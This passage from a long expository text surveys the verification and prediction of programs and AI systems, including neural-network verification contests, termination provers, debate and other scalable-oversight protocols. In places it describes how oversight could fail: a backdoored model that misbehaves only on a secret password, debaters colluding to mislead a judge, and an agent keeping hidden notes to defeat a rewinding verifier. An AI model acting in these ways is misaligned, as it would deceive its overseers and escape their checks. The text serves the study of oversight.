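The argument rests partly on the results above. A sound and complete procedure that handled every ReLU network and every linear condition in polynomial time would also solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Rice's theorem rules out any sound and complete procedure for systems as general as Turing machines. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models with fixed context windows and limited precision are not that general, so only the claim about hardness applies to them.

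Agarwal presents a second barrier, which is supposed to remain even if NP-complete problems turn out to be easy. It starts from the fact that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs. For example, a program might take a number x between 0 and 1, output 1 if x is greater than some threshold, and count as aligned if that threshold is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only when x is greater than 0.04 and at most 0.06, so a tester who tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart.

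But Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself. Such a procedure can read the threshold and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. The proof works only for a tester who can see a system's outputs but not its contents, so it establishes an important limit on black-box testing, but not on all verification. Similarly, we proved, without testing any inputs, that the party network's output is positive for infinitely many of them.

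If NP-complete problems could be solved quickly, the second barrier would disappear, because a verifier could use a ReLU network's weights to quickly determine whether a linear condition holds for every input in a box.

Agarwal illustrates the argument with a network that has two inputs and 32 hidden units, and whose output should be at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. *Interval bound propagation*, a fast method that computes a lowest and highest possible value for each unit, proved this for a smaller square covering 49% of the area, but was inconclusive for squares covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the second barrier guarantees, but a likelier explanation is that interval bounds are crude, because they ignore how the units depend on each other. The trained network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the requirement may even be false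 somewhere in the full square, in which case the method would be right not to certify it.

### What verification tools can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition is a good guide to what is feasible in practice. For each problem, a tool must prove that a neural network has a given property, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The main part of the competition grew from 16 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026.

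The tool α,β-CROWN won both years. It computes linear bounds on a network's outputs and splits the problem into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose, much as we did for the party. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part. Some of its results, from Ladner and colleagues, are below.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | correct turn advice for a range of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
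| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same label after tiny changes to an image | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | same label after tiny changes to an image | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | same label after changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is roughly 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 problems and failed on more than a third of the transformer problems. The transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU units, even after the test's designers simplified them. The designers also left out the images that were easiest to verify. Each collision-avoidance network has 300 units, each either on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, as many as the states of a 300-bit memory.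 Three tools still solved all 186 collision-avoidance problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. One set of problems consists of existing networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function but be harder to verify. Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list one such network that correctly classifies 83.5% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's label is correct and stays correct under small changes to the image. When the permitted changes are four times as large, a network trained to withstand them classifies 57% of the images correctly, and there are proofs for 35%.

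The tools make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that reports that a property holds doesn't have to supply a proof that others could check. This makes it hard to assess the result from a tool called ACT, which reported that all 200 vision transformer properties hold, far more than any other tool could prove. That may be a real advance, but the test set contains hardly any false properties, so it would seldom expose a tool that wrongly reports success. The organisers hope to require proofs eventually.

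Other researchers have tried to verify language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a test of whether the next token predicted by GPT-2 (124 million parameters) stays the same under tiny changes to the model's numerical representation of a text. The method certified 40% of 50 samples at a change of 0.002. It multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor of 2 to make up for approximations. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but some certificates were wrong. The larger factor produced no known errors, but this is only experimental evidence that it is large enough.

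The developers of the leading AI models generally don't publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The difference in the properties to be verified matters at least as much as the difference in size. It is easy to state precisely that an image classifier should give the same label after a small change to a particular picture, but nobody has a comparable specification for "never helps anyone commit fraud", so even an extremely fast verifier would have no precise property to prove.

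## Predictions that allow errors or leave details open

The halting theorem rules out a perfect predictor, but an imperfect one is often good enough. A tool can answer "unknown" when it can't decide, or be wrong about a few programs. It can also give a probability, or predict how a process will end without predicting its steps.

### Termination provers

A *termination prover* tries to prove that a program stops on every input. Many look for a *ranking function*, a whole-number quantity that falls on every pass through a loop but never drops below some floor. It can fall only finitely many times, so the loop must end.

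A program can find the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, a and b, by repeatedly replacing the larger with their difference until the two are equal. Starting with 21 and 15, it goes through (6, 15), (6, 9) and (6, 3) to (3, 3), so the answer is 3. Each round lowers the sum of the two numbers, in this case from 36 to 21, 15, 9 and 6. The sum stays positive because subtracting a smaller number from a larger one leaves a positive number. The loop therefore ends for every pair of positive whole numbers, in fewer than a + b rounds.

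A prover can find this quantity by solving for values of p, q and r that make the expression pa + qb + r fall each time the loop runs. Harder loops need more complicated expressions, and if nothing the prover tries works, it outputs "unknown", like the deciders for Busy Beaver machines. The prover may also be able to prove that a program runs forever. For example, if a is 5 and b is 0, the program above keeps subtracting 0 from 5, and the prover can detect that the state has repeated.

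If the prover has no bugs and models the programming language correctly, its answer "terminates" is a theorem. But nobody can say in general which programs it will fail on, and some of them are very short. For example, one loop halves n if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. Mathematicians have studied this loop for decades, but nobody has proved that it ends for every positive n.

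The annual software verification competition SV-COMP compares such tools. The 2026 edition ran 61 tools on 36,402 tasks with C programs, and termination was one of six properties it tested (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). PROTON ranked first for termination, followed by UAutomizer and AProVE, the same three tools that led in 2025 (SV-COMP, 2026).

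The 2025 rules rewarded caution. A tool earned 2 points for correctly answering "terminates" and nothing for "unknown", but lost 32 points for wrongly answering "terminates". Guessing "terminates" raised a tool's expected score only if it was right more than 94% of the time. A correct "runs forever" earned a point only with a valid *witness*, a description of an endless run that another program can check. Evidence for termination has had less scrutiny. The organisers made checking it optional in 2026, and SV-COMP (2026) announces that it will be mandatory from 2027. The change could affect PROTON, which sometimes falls back on "high-confidence" checks that may not amount to proof.

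### Language models as termination predictors

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave five language models the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition. About two thirds of the programs terminate. Each model answered 20 times per program. To score a model, the researchers drew ten of its answers at random and counted the result as "unknown" if their verdicts disagreed.

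| Model | Score | Unknown | Correct "runs forever" answers with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 41% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 27% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind PROTON. The comparison is rough, because the models were not official entries and ran on different hardware with different limits. Both models date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

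Abstaining when the answers disagreed greatly improved the weaker models' scores. Qwen3-32B scored only 225 with a single answer per program. But ten matching answers don't prove that the answer is correct, since a model can make the same mistake ten times. Even GPT-5 gave a valid witness for fewer than half of its correct "runs forever" answers. All the models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once.

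The models may have seen these public tasks during training. Sultan and colleagues found that renaming the functions and variables didn't affect performance, which is some evidence against memorisation. But renaming doesn't change a program's structure, so a model could still recognise a program it had seen.

They also asked models to state exactly which inputs make a program run forever. For the divisor program, if the inputs can be any whole numbers, the answer is "a and b differ, and at least one of them is zero or negative". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a condition equivalent to the human annotators' in 87% of attempts on 40 short programs, and in 77% on 40 others whose conditions involved products or squares.

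### Being right about most programs

A predictor could also be useful if it failed on only a tiny fraction of programs. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) gives a proof, first published in 2006, that such a predictor of halting is possible for one common kind of Turing machine. The machine's tape has a left end, and the computation breaks off if the head moves past that end.

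Hamkins and Miasnikov's tester runs an n-state machine until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to a state it has already been in. One of these must happen within n steps. In the first two cases the tester reports whether the machine halts, and in the third it gives no answer. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved that the share of n-state machines for which the tester gives an answer approaches 100% as n grows.

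The proof treats the rule table as random. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, each rule it uses is equally likely to move the head left or right, so the head takes a random walk from the left end of the tape. The head falls off at the first step with probability 1/2 and within three steps with probability 5/8. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a walk of this kind eventually falls off with probability 1. A machine with enough states is very unlikely to repeat a state before the head falls off.

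The tester therefore succeeds because almost every random machine breaks down before it does anything interesting. By a rough calculation, it still fails on about a fifth of machines with 215 states, and its failure rate falls to 1% only when machines have tens of millions of states.

The proof doesn't work if the tape extends forever in both directions, because the head has nowhere to fall off. For those machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov could identify only an easy group of about 13.5%, whose rules never lead to the halt state. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) say it is still an open question whether a tester's success rate can approach 100% on two-way tapes.

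In *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, Valmari (2013) calls the one-way result an example of "an anomaly stealing the result". He illustrates this with a made-up version of C++ in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text is all spaces. Every C++ program has an equivalent in this language, yet a tester that counts spaces is right about nearly all programs.

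In other languages, the failures can't become arbitrarily rare. Suppose a compiler ignores everything after the end of a program, and we want to know whether programs halt when given their own text as input. For any tester, we can write the program D from the halting proof, which does the opposite of what the tester predicts. We can then add any text to the end of D, and the tester will fail on each of these copies too. The copies make up at least a fixed fraction of all programs of any given length greater than D's. That fraction may be tiny, so the tester could still be right almost all the time. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of efficient programming languages, no algorithm's error rate can approach zero.

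Even a 99.99% success rate on random programs would be little evidence of how well the tester works on programs people use, because nobody writes software by filling in a rule table at random. Programs like the Goldbach program are rare, but the tester's success on other programs doesn't help someone who wants to know whether this one halts. An attacker who knows how the tester works can choose a program on which it fails, and Valmari points out that every tester fails on infinitely many programs.

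### Betting on mathematical claims

A forecaster who can't prove whether a program halts might still give a sensible probability that it does. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what we know, including theorems nobody has proved yet. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed a theory of *logical induction* to deal with this.

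"Logical Induction" describes a market with a share for each mathematical claim. A share is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the market's probability for that claim. Every day, a slow but reliable process publishes more theorems, and the market sets new prices. The traders are all the programs that can decide what to buy and sell in polynomial time.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems published so far. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can exploit it. Suppose a share in "P halts" and a share in "P never halts" together kept costing 80 cents. A trader could buy both every day and gain 20 cents each time, whichever claim is true. A market that meets the criterion must therefore eventually price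 the pair at close to $1.

The same reasoning applies to very long computations. Suppose a fast procedure generates one program per day, and every program halts, though some run for longer than the age of the universe. A trader could buy a share in "today's program halts" whenever it cost less than 90 cents, waiting for earlier bets to pay off before risking more. If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, the trader's winnings would grow without limit. So the price on the day each program appears must eventually be near $1, long before the program halts.

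If all the programs on the list provably run forever, the price of "today's program halts" approaches 0. If they run forever but no proof exists, that price may stay above 0. Even then, the price of "today's program halts within the time limit" approaches 0 for any limit that a program can compute from the day number.

These results don't solve the halting problem, because they describe long-run behavior and give no bound on when the prices become reliable. We could replace the prices for the first trillion days with nonsense and the market would still meet the criterion. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about today's price for a single claim, such as "the Goldbach program halts". The limit on calibrated systems also still applies. If each day's program halts exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, the price approaches 50 cents, which is a poor forecast for each program.

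Garrabrant and his co-authors found an algorithm that meets the criterion. They require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, which guarantees that some set of prices leaves the traders with almost no chance of profit. But the algorithm has to simulate more and more traders and search a vast number of possible prices, so it is far too slow to use.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

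If a language model behaves well on 1,000 randomly chosen requests, its developers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, it would fail about 3 million times in a billion requests.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate a bound on a model's unsafe mistakes. They rely on a theorem that concerns worst-case bounds for arbitrary sets of possible responses and depends on an unproved assumption. The theorem does not rule out estimating how often a particular model fails on ordinary requests.

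In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to forecast rare harmful responses from limited samples. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model will respond harmfully, which can be tiny even for the riskiest requests. The highest probability they find grows in a regular way as they test more requests, so they fit a curve to the highest values and extrapolate. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

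This is much better than assuming that a harm is impossible because no test produced it, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, so the forecast can quickly become too low if people search for requests that break the model.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tried to estimate the probabilities of even rarer events in a 2025 ICLR paper. For transformers with one, two or four layers, they estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice on inputs from a known distribution. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4 billion samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of the event.

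One approach, *importance sampling*, picks inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects the estimate for that choice. Another fits a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates from it how often the token would score highest. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling needs to find inputs that produce the token, so it would probably miss a model that misbehaves only when it receives a secret password. Using the activations could help there, provided the fitted distribution is accurate far from the typical inputs used to fit it.

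### Predicting the result but not the moves

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that nobody can predict everything a superintelligence will do. A person who could predict its every decision could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This is impossible because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The argument is plausible for an unaided person who has to predict every decision, but it doesn't show that most decisions are unpredictable. A beginner can often predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal or there is an obvious checkmate. Yampolskiy accepts that we can do better than chance. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who makes predictions with a powerful computer, since together they might be as capable as the superintelligence.

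Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed a similar case in essays from 2008. He could not predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves, because if he could, he would play as well as Kasparov. But he could confidently predict that Kasparov would beat him. The result can get easier to predict as the opponent gets stronger, even though the moves get harder to predict.

This matters for the more sweeping claim in *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) that the problem of controlling advanced AI has no solution. People who want an AI system to be safe need to know that its actions won't lead to disaster, but they may not need to know what those actions will be.

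But the chess prediction depends on knowing that Kasparov wants to win. If he had decided to let a child beat him, his skill would make him more likely to lose. It also helps that chess moves affect nothing outside the game. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Without knowing the route, he can predict that they will arrive, but he can't tell from the destination alone whether his friend will break the speed limit. To predict that a powerful system will be safe, we would need to know the task it is trying to complete and everything it cares about that bears on safety.

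In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that we can have such knowledge. If a system's goals are just a summary of what it tends to do, they say, using them to predict its behaviour is circular. If it acquires its goals in training, we can't be sure what it has learned. A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze might start painting the floor red when someone gives it red paint. Writing goals directly into a system would solve the problem, but they see no sign that advanced AI will have such goals.

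We can infer from Kasparov's past games that he tries to win and use this to predict his next game, just as we predict that a rabbit will eat a carrot tomorrow, so the charge of circularity is overstated. The actual weakness of such inferences, as the robot example shows, is that two different goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no simple procedure could predict whether a highly intelligent system will act safely, because the system could run the procedure on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance, which they think is impossible. But a prediction that an action will be safe doesn't reveal which action the system will choose. A chess program that considers only legal moves can predict that its move will be legal before it has computed which move to play.

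## Checking an answer with less work than finding it

People who cannot predict a system's answer may still be able to check it. For some questions, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it, so a weak checker can check answers from a much more powerful system.

### Certificates

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying two numbers on a blackboard:

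193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Cole reportedly spent the Sundays of three years finding these factors. The two factors are a certificate that the number is composite, because anyone can check the multiplication by hand in a few minutes without knowing how Cole found them or whether he was usually right.

Another example is the earlier party problem, with 100 possible guests. No known method can always quickly find a guest list that obeys the rules, but we can check a proposed list just by going through the rules one by one. Logicians call a list that obeys them all a *satisfying assignment*, because it assigns "true" or "false" to each variable in a way that satisfies every condition.

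The class *NP* consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every correct "yes" has a certificate that a checker can verify in polynomial time, and no wrong "yes" has one. The definition doesn't require certificates for "no" answers. For example, there is no known type of certificate for "no guest list obeys all the rules" that is always short.

### Freivalds' check

Some answers are easy to check without any extra data, as long as the checker can make random choices. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a check for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a program multiplies

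A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8)

and outputs C = (19 22; 43 51), where a semicolon starts a new row. The last entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

The checker picks a vector r whose entries are randomly 0 or 1, and computes A(Br) and Cr. These are equal whenever C is the correct product. For our wrong C, the four possible vectors give the following results.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
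| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

The check exposes the error exactly when the second entry of r is 1, because that entry multiplies the column with the mistake. For matrices of any size, if C has a wrong entry in column j, switching the jth entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, so the difference cannot be zero for both values. The check therefore catches a wrong product for at least half of all choices of r, however small the mistake.

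Each repetition of the check with a new random vector at least halves the chance that a wrong product passes. After 20 rounds, that chance is less than one in a million, while a correct product always passes. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the standard method takes 10¹² multiplications of numbers. One round of the check takes about 3 × 10⁸, so 20 rounds take less than a hundredth of the work.

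The program must not have access to r in advance. If it had access and r were (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column and still pass the check.

### Checking an answer without certifying the program

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined a *program checker*. The checker receives a program P that is supposed to solve some problem, together with an input x, and it can also run P on other inputs. It must meet two requirements:

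- If P is right on every input, the checker almost certainly accepts P's answer to x.
- If P's answer to x is wrong, the checker almost certainly rejects it.

If P answers x correctly but makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject. So when it accepts, we learn that the answer to x is almost certainly right, but nothing about what P will do on any other input.

Checking individual outputs avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem. No method can decide, for every program, whether it always multiplies matrices correctly, since that is a non-trivial behavioural property. But Freivalds' check begins only after the program has stopped and produced a matrix. It tests whether that matrix is the product of A and B, which depends only on the three matrices, whatever program produced the answer. Every answer needs a new check, and if the program never stops, there is nothing to check.

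Checkers can also verify some negative answers. Suppose a program P outputs that two computer networks have different patterns of connections, so that no renaming of the computers would turn one network into the other. The checker picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles the names and runs P to test whether the result matches the first network. If the patterns differ, a correct program always gets this right. If they are the same, the shuffled network contains no clue about which one it came from, so P is right only half the time. The probability that a wrong answer passes 20 rounds is about one in a million.

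### Claims that have no certificate

A claim that a program halts has a certificate, which is a record of the finished run that a checker can follow step by step. But a claim that a program never halts has no certificate in general, even with no limit on the certificate's length or the checker's running time.

Not every program that runs forever has a certificate showing that it does. If every one did, we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible, by running a program while searching for its certificate, as in the proof of Gödel's first theorem. Some programs do have such certificates, for example a formal proof that they run forever.

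The table below applies this to claims that an AI system might make.

| Claim | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| "This input crashes the program" | one run on that input |
| "This number is composite" | two factors |
| "No timetable meets all these constraints" | trying every timetable, with no short certificate known in general |
| "No input of any length crashes this program" | a proof, if someone finds one |
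| "This contract is fair" | nothing, until someone defines "fair" precisely |

Some claims in an answer can be easier to check than others. If a coding assistant reports that it has fixed a security flaw, we can run the known attack and see whether it still works. If the assistant adds that the program has no other flaws, a failed attack is only weak evidence for that claim.

The timetable claim covers finitely many cases, unlike the claim about inputs of any length. A checker can get help with finite claims like this one by asking questions.

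### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that depend on random choices. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced the idea in 1985. The proof must be *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and *sound*, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability.

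The test with shuffled networks is an interactive proof. A more general tool is the *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990. It lets a verifier check the sum of a huge number of values without adding them up.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal may come to a party. At least one of Ada and Ben must come, and Ben and Cal must not both come. The prover claims that exactly four guest lists obey these rules. Let a, b and c be 1 for guests who come and 0 for those who stay away. Then the polynomial

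g(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(1 − bc)

equals 1 for every list that obeys both rules and 0 for every other list. The claim is therefore that its eight values add up to 4.

The prover and verifier calculate modulo a prime number, here 101, and the verifier picks random numbers from 0 to 100. They proceed as follows:

1. The prover adds up g over both values of b and c, leaving a open, and sends the result, 2a + 1. The verifier adds its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4, as claimed. The verifier then picks a random number for a, say 5. The prover now has to defend the value of 2a + 1 at that point, which is 11.
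2. With a = 5, the prover adds up g over c and sends 4b² − 13b + 10. The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, which add up to 11. The verifier picks b = 3, where the value is 7.
3. With a = 5 and b = 3, the prover sends 21c − 7. The values at 0 and 1 are −7 and 14, which add up to 7. The verifier picks c = 2, where the value is 35.
4. The verifier computes g(5, 3, 2) = (5 + 3 − 15)(1 − 6) = 35 and accepts.

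A guest list with a = 5 makes no sense, but testing such values makes it hard for the prover to cheat. Suppose the prover falsely claims that there are five valid lists. To pass the first test, it must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 3a + 1. The true polynomial is 2a + 1, and two different lines meet at most once. Unless the verifier picks the point where they meet, the prover has to defend another false value in the next round. If the verifier picks a = 5, for example, the prover must defend 16 when the true value is 11.

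In the second round the polynomials have degree 2, so a false one can agree with the true one at most at two points. The verifier rejects any polynomial whose degree is too high. Overall, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most (1 + 2 + 1)/101, or about 4%. With a prime above 10¹⁸ instead of 101, the risk is negligible.

For 100 guests, the verifier reads 100 fairly short polynomials and computes a single value of g, whereas adding up every case would take about 10³⁰ steps. The protocol can also show that no list obeys the rules, because the sum is then 0. The prime has to be larger than the number of lists so that a positive count cannot equal 0 modulo the prime. So a claim with no known short certificate can still have a short interactive proof, although the prover may need an enormous amount of time.

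### What one prover and two provers can establish

*IP* is the class of questions for which a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every correct "yes". In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the sum-check protocol to prove that IP equals PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory.

Whether a program with n bits of memory halts is one of these questions. A prover can therefore convince a verifier that such a program never halts, and the verifier's work grows only polynomially with n, even if the program passes through nearly 2ⁿ states before repeating one.

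A verifier can check more when it questions two provers who cannot communicate, because it can compare their answers, as detectives do with suspects in separate rooms. Two such provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of claims whose certificates are exponentially long.

In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and four co-authors proved that the verifier can check far more if the provers share entangled quantum particles. Measurements of these particles can be correlated in ways that ordinary shared notes cannot reproduce, although the provers still cannot use them to send messages. The theorem is MIP\* = RE, where MIP\* is the class of questions that such provers can help to settle and RE is the class of questions where every "yes" is a claim that something exists. For example, two entangled provers can convince a weak verifier that a program halts, however long the run is. The verifier's work depends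 on the length of the program, so it may be tiny compared with the work of reading a record of the run.

This doesn't contradict the halting theorem, because the verifier relies on provers that already have the right strategy. No computable function of the program's length can bound how much entanglement they need. The result also doesn't extend to claims that a program never halts, because no such protocol can confirm this for every program that runs forever.

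### Debate

AI safety researchers hope to use similar methods for *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too complex for people to check directly. A practical prover can't take exponential time, so much of this work uses *doubly efficient* protocols, in which an honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than the prover.

Another obstacle is that the sum-check protocol requires a computation that we can write as a polynomial, and nobody can write human judgement as one. Theorists instead treat a person, or a database such as the web, as an *oracle*, a box that answers questions but hides its workings. A result *relativizes* if it holds for every oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, and quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that a result must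 relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides who wins. Suppose they disagree about the result of a computation with a trillion steps. One debater states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The other, who disputes the result, picks the half that contains a mistake. They divide that half in the same way, and after about 40 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check. That step can be a query to any oracle, such as a question to a person.

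Irving and his co-authors proved that debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras later developed doubly efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time.

According to Chen and colleagues, debate assumes that the systems have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. The 2018 proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If both systems aim to mislead the judge, neither has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes.

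Debate has some experimental support. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews several studies that compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. Judges were more accurate with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But in such debates the researchers assign one side the correct answer, so the studies don't test whether a debater would argue for the correct answer without being assigned it.

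### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A truthful debater can lose even when it knows that its opponent is wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It argues that the number has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Fast tests can show that the number is composite without revealing a factor, so the honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false. But it might have to factor the number to find out which one, and that could take longer than the age of the universe. If it challenges a statement that is true, it loses.

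A judge could settle this case by running the fast test, but many arguments have no such test. The dishonest debater needs only an argument whose flaw is hard to find, and may not know where the flaw is either. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied with *prover–estimator debate*. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a probability it considers wrong and argue that it should be higher or lower.

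Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be right. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right, which leaves the whole argument with a chance of about 0.004%. The prover must then show that some of these estimates are too low.

But a correct argument with 1,000 fragile steps could fail in the same way. The guarantee for honest provers therefore depends on a *stability* assumption (roughly, that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion). Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. It isn't clear how many important questions have arguments this stable.

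### A single prover and a tolerant question

Chen and colleagues try to avoid needing a truthful debater by using only one prover. This cannot work for every computation. Suppose a computation finds whether the number of "yes" answers from a million people is odd or even. Changing any one answer changes the result, so the verifier would have to check all of them.

Some computations are *robust*, meaning that their output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose that changing up to 1% of the answers never changes the output. A prover who wants to defend a false output must misreport more than 1% of them. A verifier who checks 459 answers at random will catch at least one false answer with 99% probability, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten billion. The hard part of the protocol is preventing the prover from changing its answers after learning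 which ones the verifier will check.

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers is not very meaningful. But one of their own examples is a long legal contract that fails if a single passage is bad. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, but with 1,000 passages and five people for each, changing three of the 5,000 answers could still reverse the verdict. To catch such a change reliably, the verifier would need to sample well over 1,000 answers, which is more than it takes to ask one person about every passage.

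### Rewinding the prover

If the prover is an AI system running on the verifier's own computer, the verifier can also save a snapshot of it, ask a question, then restore the snapshot and ask a different question. The system will not remember the first one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) builds a proof system on this.

The prover first computes a long, error-resistant record of the whole computation, including the oracle's answers, but does not send it. The verifier then queries the prover for a few entries, restoring it to the same snapshot before each query so that no reply can depend on the other queries. The program tested by Blum and Kannan's checker likewise answers each query independently of the others.

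Guan and colleagues also assume that the computation is robust, but their protocol does not need a truthful prover or any cryptography. The verifier studies the structure of the computation once. After that, its time per input depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on how robust the computation is, while the honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. A dishonest prover deceives the verifier with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the protocol reduces this as far as needed.

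Tests of the protocol used images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that saw only six pixels of an image at a time and recognised the digit correctly in 59.4% of random views. The computation ran it on many different views and reported whether most of them supported a given digit. In the largest test, this took 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle calls. Across all the tests, the verifier typically made about 76 calls, with a risk of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. Verification saved time only for computations with more than about seven million calls. In the largest test, it took an eighth as long as doing the computation directly.

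These experiments show that the protocol runs efficiently when the prover is conventional software. They do not test whether a language model could be the prover for a question about a contract or a company's records. For such a question, someone would first have to write the whole task as a fixed computation with calls to human judges.

The guarantee also fails if the prover has any memory that the verifier does not restore. An AI agent that can save a file elsewhere or email itself could leave notes about earlier questions. Rewinding is therefore best suited to isolated systems.

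### Models that prove their own answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum developed *self-proving models*, which learn to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that it is right. They trained a model to do this for greatest common divisors. For 21 and 15, it should answer 3 and supply the equation

3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21.

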